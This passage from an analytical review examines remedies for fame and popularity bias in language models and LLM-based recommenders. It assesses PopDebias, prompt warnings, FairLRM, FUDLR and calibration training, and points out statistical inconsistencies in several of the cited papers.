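As before, *F* is relative fame and *q* is the market's probability. The coefficient *d* is the change in bias for each doubling of relative fame. If the two forecasts typically differ by ten points for other reasons and *F* has a standard deviation of 2, then 500 questions give *d* a standard error of about 0.002. If *d* is negative, the trained model gives less weight to fame. The training could also overshoot, so the researchers would still have to compare the trained model's forecasts with results or reliable odds to tell whether it now gives fame the right weight.

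The mix of training questions should vary too. One group of models could train on questions in which half the contenders are obscure, and another on ordinary news questions, in which few are. The arithmetic at the start of this section predicts a weaker correction in the second group, because obscure contenders are too rare there to contribute much to the total score.

Finally, the researchers should test the trained models on tasks that the reward did not cover. A model that learns not to overrate famous football teams may still prefer headphones from famous brands. The researchers could check whether the correction carries over by running the brand and citation swaps from earlier studies on the same model before and after the forecasting training.

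## What else reduces the bias, and at what cost?

Calibration training changes the model itself. Other remedies change its training data, the prompt, the options it is given or its answers after it produces them. Most of these can make famous names appear less often, but that is an improvement only if the model overweighted fame to begin with, and several of the published tests can't show whether it did.

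### Dividing fame out of the answer

PopDebias, the correction that Abdallah and colleagues propose alongside PopMCQ, adjusts the probabilities a model gives to the options in a multiple-choice question. It assumes that each probability is proportional to a factor for fame times the belief the model would have without it, and tries to remove the first factor. It has three steps:

1. Estimate the strength of the bias, *b*. On a labelled sample, by default 10% of the questions, a small regression learns to predict how much more famous the model's choice is than the right answer. Its inputs are the chosen option's fame and rank in fame, the highest fame of any option, the variance in fame and the model's top probability.
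2. Multiply each option's probability by *w*ᵢ = 1 − *b* × Pop(*i*) / (highest Pop), then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Call these *q*ᵢ.
3. Soften the confidence by mixing in an even split: final probability = γ*q*ᵢ + (1 − γ)/4, where γ = 1 − *b* × *c* × ψ.

Here *c* is the model's original top probability. The factor ψ is 0 when all four options are equally famous and approaches 1 when one has nearly all the fame. The third step lowers confidence but leaves the options in the same order.

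In the paper's example, the right answer is C, but the model prefers A. With no regression available, a simpler formula gives a *b* of 0.73.

| Option | Fame | Original probability | Weight *w* | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 40% | 0.27 | 22.2% |
| B | 0.60 | 25% | 0.52 | 26.9% |
| C (right) | 0.35 | 20% | 0.72 | 29.7% |
| D | 0.40 | 15% | 0.68 | 21.2% |

The model's choice changes from A to C. (The paper reports 28.4% for C because it sets ψ to 1, where its own formula gives about 0.05.) If *b* had been below about 0.62, A would have stayed first. The arithmetic doesn't depend on which option is right, so if the answer had been A, the same steps would have made a right answer wrong.

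### A test that rewards any penalty on fame

In the popular trap, PopDebias raised accuracy by an average of 27.6 percentage points across eight models. Falcon-7B went from 26.5% to 76.2%. In the reverse control, where the right answer is meant to be the most famous option, the same models gained 2.2 points. Abdallah and colleagues conclude that the method corrects answers only when fame conflicts with truth. The averages for all 22 models follow the same pattern:

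| Version | Right answer's rank in fame | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular trap | Always last | 43.8% | 75.8% |
| Gradient | Last, unless replaced by a baseline question | 42.4% | 64.5% |
| Direct contest | Varies | 40.1% | 55.9% |
| None of the above | Last, with a score of 0 | 14.5% | 25.9% |
| Baseline | Varies | 42.5% | 49.6% |
| Reverse control | First, unless replaced by a baseline question | 43.3% | 45.8% |

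The weights fall as fame rises, so the method can only move a model's choice to a less famous option. In the trap, the right answer is the least famous of the four, so a program that always chose the least famous option would score 100% without reading the question. A penalty on fame can therefore correct wrong answers there but can never make a right answer wrong, whether or not the model is biased.

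The penalty should have the opposite effect in the reverse control, because it can only do harm when the right answer is the most famous option. The small gain there must therefore come from the baseline questions used where a reversed version was impossible.

The seven-point gain at baseline is the most relevant to ordinary use, but the right answers tend to be obscure in the baseline questions too. Gemma-3-1B does no better than guessing on the baseline version of EntityQuestions, yet its choices are on average 0.23 more popular than the right answers. Random guessing would produce a wrong answer three times in four, so the wrong options are probably about 0.3 more popular on average than the right ones.

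The labelled sample could make the problem worse if it came from the trap. The choice's rank in fame is one of the regression's inputs, so the regression could learn that any choice except the least famous option is wrong. Abdallah and colleagues don't say which version the sample came from, and they report no test on a mixture of versions.

Suppose a mixture of questions is half traps, with a right answer at a fame of 0.2 and three wrong ones at 1, and half reversed questions, with a right answer at 1 and three wrong ones at 0.2. A model that is right 45% of the time on both kinds picks an option with a fame of 1 in 55% of the traps, where it is 0.8 too famous, and in 45% of the reversed questions, where it is right. The highest fame and the variance are the same in both kinds, so the regression has little information to distinguish them. It would predict that every famous choice is about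 0.55 × 0.8, or 0.44, too famous. With the resulting penalty, the model would drop a famous answer whenever an obscure rival had more than about 61% of its probability. This would correct some of the traps but introduce errors in some of the reversed questions, where each right answer has three obscure rivals.

Real exams differ in the same way, depending on who wrote the wrong options. Zotos and colleagues replaced the wrong options in a set of school science questions with ones written by language models. Always choosing the option most prevalent in Wikipedia scored 34.0% with the original wrong options, 39.0% with Qwen3-80B's and 19.4% with GPT-OSS-120B's. Guessing scores 25%. Their measure of prevalence is not the same as fame, but the finding probably applies to fame too. A correction fitted to one version of an exam could shift answers in the wrong direction on another, even when the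 questions and right answers are identical.

### Warnings, worked examples and step-by-step prompts

Changing the prompt is much easier than adjusting probabilities. Abdallah and colleagues tried a warning that popular options may be wrong, and a prompt telling the model to think through each option step by step and ignore how well known it is. They report gains of 0 to 4 points on the MuSiQue traps, but two of the eight results in their own table are losses of about 4 points:

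| Model | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 45.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 37.8% | 42.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.6% | 35.2% | 36.7% |
| Phi-4 | 52.6% | 52.7% | 48.3% |

On average, the warning added 0.1 points and the step-by-step prompt added 0.8. The second figure is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the researchers' standard scoring uses the probabilities of the four letters immediately after the prompt, which would leave the model no room to write out its reasoning. When Lehmann and colleagues let models write out their reasoning, the effect of popularity became negligible in the two larger models.

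Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy by one point, and adding ten raised it by two. The paper also reports that the examples made the model choose popular options more often. But the reported accuracy and rate of choosing popular options with ten examples add up to 102.3%. The total can't exceed 100%, because the right answer is always the least popular option.

Prompts can change recommendations a lot, but not always usefully. When Lichtenberg and colleagues asked GPT-4 for niche films, nearly all of its accurate recommendations disappeared.

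### Making room for rare items

A general request for variety may fail because the model doesn't know which items the shop counts as popular. *Bridging Semantic Understanding and Popularity Bias with LLMs* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that models asked for a diverse list of films mostly named popular films from different genres. The paper's method, FairLRM, works entirely through the prompt. It labels the most-watched 20% of films as popular and the rest as niche, and labels each user by which kind they mostly watch. The prompt then tells the model to recommend more films of that kind to the user.

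With the commercial model Qwen-max, FairLRM raised the share of all niche films that appeared in at least one user's list from 1.3% to 6.2%. Simply asking for diversity produced a share of 5.8%. Luo and colleagues report that FairLRM also made the recommendations more accurate, which would mean that reducing the bias had no downside.

But the user labels can't explain the film result. Only 9 of the 138,493 users in the film data count as niche under the labelling rule used for that result. For almost everyone else, the model was asked to recommend more popular films, yet its recommendations covered more niche ones.

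The paper's accuracy figures are also inconsistent. Mean reciprocal rank averages 1 divided by the position of the first right item in each list. F1 combines the share of the list that is right with the share of all right items that the list contains. If a list of ten has *h* right items, the first must appear by position 11 − *h*, so the reciprocal rank is at least 1/(11 − *h*), while F1 is at most 2*h*/(10 + *h*). For every possible *h*, the reciprocal rank is therefore at least a quarter of F1. On books, FairLRM's F1 is 0.715, so its mean reciprocal rank should be at least about 0.18, but the paper reports 0.035. Until someone resolves this, the results are poor evidence that the method doesn't reduce accuracy.

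A shop that trains its own recommender can intervene earlier. *Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on people's viewing and buying histories. Reweighting gives examples with popular items less influence during training. Reranking penalises popular items in the final list without changing the model. FUDLR, the paper's own method, estimates which training examples contribute most to the bias, then adjusts the model's parameters to approximate what they would have been without those examples.

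| Method | Hit rate, films | Rare items, films | Hit rate, games | Rare items, games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.20% | 32.6% | 3.04% | 41.6% |
| Reweighting | 1.80% | 45.3% | 1.35% | 35.3% |
| Reranking | 1.02% | 40.8% | 1.56% | 39.2% |
| Both | 0.84% | 50.1% | 1.26% | 40.8% |
| FUDLR | 2.26% | 32.8% | 3.12% | 42.1% |

The figures are for the top five recommendations, and a rare item is any item outside the most popular 20%. For films, reweighting and reranking increased the share of rare items but reduced accuracy. Using both methods together raised that share by about 17.5 percentage points but lost more than half of the hits. For games, the methods reduced both accuracy and the share of rare items.

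FUDLR avoided the loss by changing very little. It raised the share of rare films by only 0.2 points, and its better hit rate for films amounts to three extra hits in 5,000 test cases. Its main advantage is speed, since it took 1.3 hours compared with 41.6 for the combined method. When the researchers set it to reduce bias without regard to accuracy, it raised the share of rare films further, but the hit rate fell to 1.84%.

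Some of the lost hits may not be real losses, given how incomplete such records are.

### Adding information about obscure items

Improving what the model knows about rare items is a more promising approach than penalising popular ones. *Preserving Item Semantics for Free* (2026) gave a recommender extra pretraining and measured how often its top five suggestions included the right item. On Amazon toys, this rate rose from 2.9% to 3.9% for items outside the most popular 20%. The rate for popular items went from 3.0 to 2.4 times as high, so it must also have risen slightly, from about 8.7% to 9.4%. On the games platform Steam, the ratio fell from 51 to 28, which is still large. *FineSID* (2026), which gives items new internal codes, reports improvements for both popular and rare items, with larger ones for rare items.

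These methods avoid the usual trade-off because they add evidence. But they mainly narrow gaps in the model's knowledge, and it could still overrate a famous product after learning more about its rivals.

Better information about the user can also help. Some systems have one language model summarise a user's tastes and another make recommendations from the summary. *SPLiT*, an anonymous conference submission, reports that these summaries tend to overstate the user's interest in popular genres. Its method generates several summaries and picks the one with the highest predicted success, after subtracting a penalty if the summary leans further towards popular genres than the user's history does. Hit rate rose by 6.9% over the best alternative, and a score that rewards putting the right items near the top rose by 13.8%. Since the method also selects for predicted success, these gains don't show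 how much the penalty contributed.

### How much fame to remove

Any correction that penalises fame can remove too much. Among pairs of well-known countries, the better-known one is the more populous 68% of the time. Suppose a model uses only fame and gives the better-known country a 75% chance of being more populous, which is seven points too high. Removing fame entirely would lower its estimate to 50%, which is 18 points too low, and its choices would fall from 68% right to 50%. The correction would improve the model's probabilities only if they had started above 86%, more than 18 points too high.

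The model multiplies the odds by three for fame, when fame justifies a factor of about 2.1. The right correction divides the odds by 1.4, while removing the fame factor entirely divides them by three. PopDebias has no term for the weight that fame deserves, so it treats the whole factor as an error, and only the size of *b* limits how much it removes.

How much accuracy is lost depends on what other evidence the model has. Nothing is lost if the model knows both populations, but hiding companies' names made forecasts of their credit ratings worse.

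Recommender methods differ in how much popularity bias they are meant to remove. According to *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026), IFairLRS is designed to match each group of items' share of the recommendations to its share of users' histories, while GPTRec is trained with a reward for accuracy minus a penalty for the average popularity of the recommended items. Matching users' histories leaves popular films in place for people who like them. The effect of GPTRec's penalty depends on its size, and too large a penalty would steer those people away from films they would enjoy.

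### What works without access to the model

| Where the remedy acts | Examples | What it requires | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Evening out mentions, reweighting | Control over training | Less accurate on what most people want |
| Model weights | Calibration rewards, FUDLR | The weights and suitable examples | Too little change, or none outside the trained task |
| Prompt | Warnings, hidden names, FairLRM | Ordinary access, plus popularity data for FairLRM | Little effect, or loss of useful context |
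| Candidate list | Naming every product or contender | A complete list | Whoever makes the list may leave out the obscure |
| Output | PopDebias, reranking | Fame scores, plus option probabilities for PopDebias | Discarding famous answers that are right |

Someone using a commercial chatbot can apply only the last three kinds, and even then usually can't use PopDebias. It requires the probability of every option, which most such services don't provide, and labelled questions of the same kind as the ones the user cares about.

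Users don't seem to gain much from repeatedly trying to steer a recommender through their own behaviour. In *Can We Steer the Black-Box?* (2026), software agents acting as users tried to lead a recommender towards rare items. They found some sooner during the first 20 rounds, but after 40 rounds every strategy was still finding few and did little better than acting at random.

Supplying information is a better option for an ordinary user. Someone making a purchase can give the model a full list of products with prices and specifications, so that it doesn't have to recall any names. If the brand's record shouldn't count, the user can replace the names with letters. For a factual comparison, the user can ask for each figure separately and then compare them, because the models that Lehmann and colleagues tested did better at giving figures than at choosing between options. The user doesn't need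 to estimate how biased the model is, but does need to know which obscure options exist.
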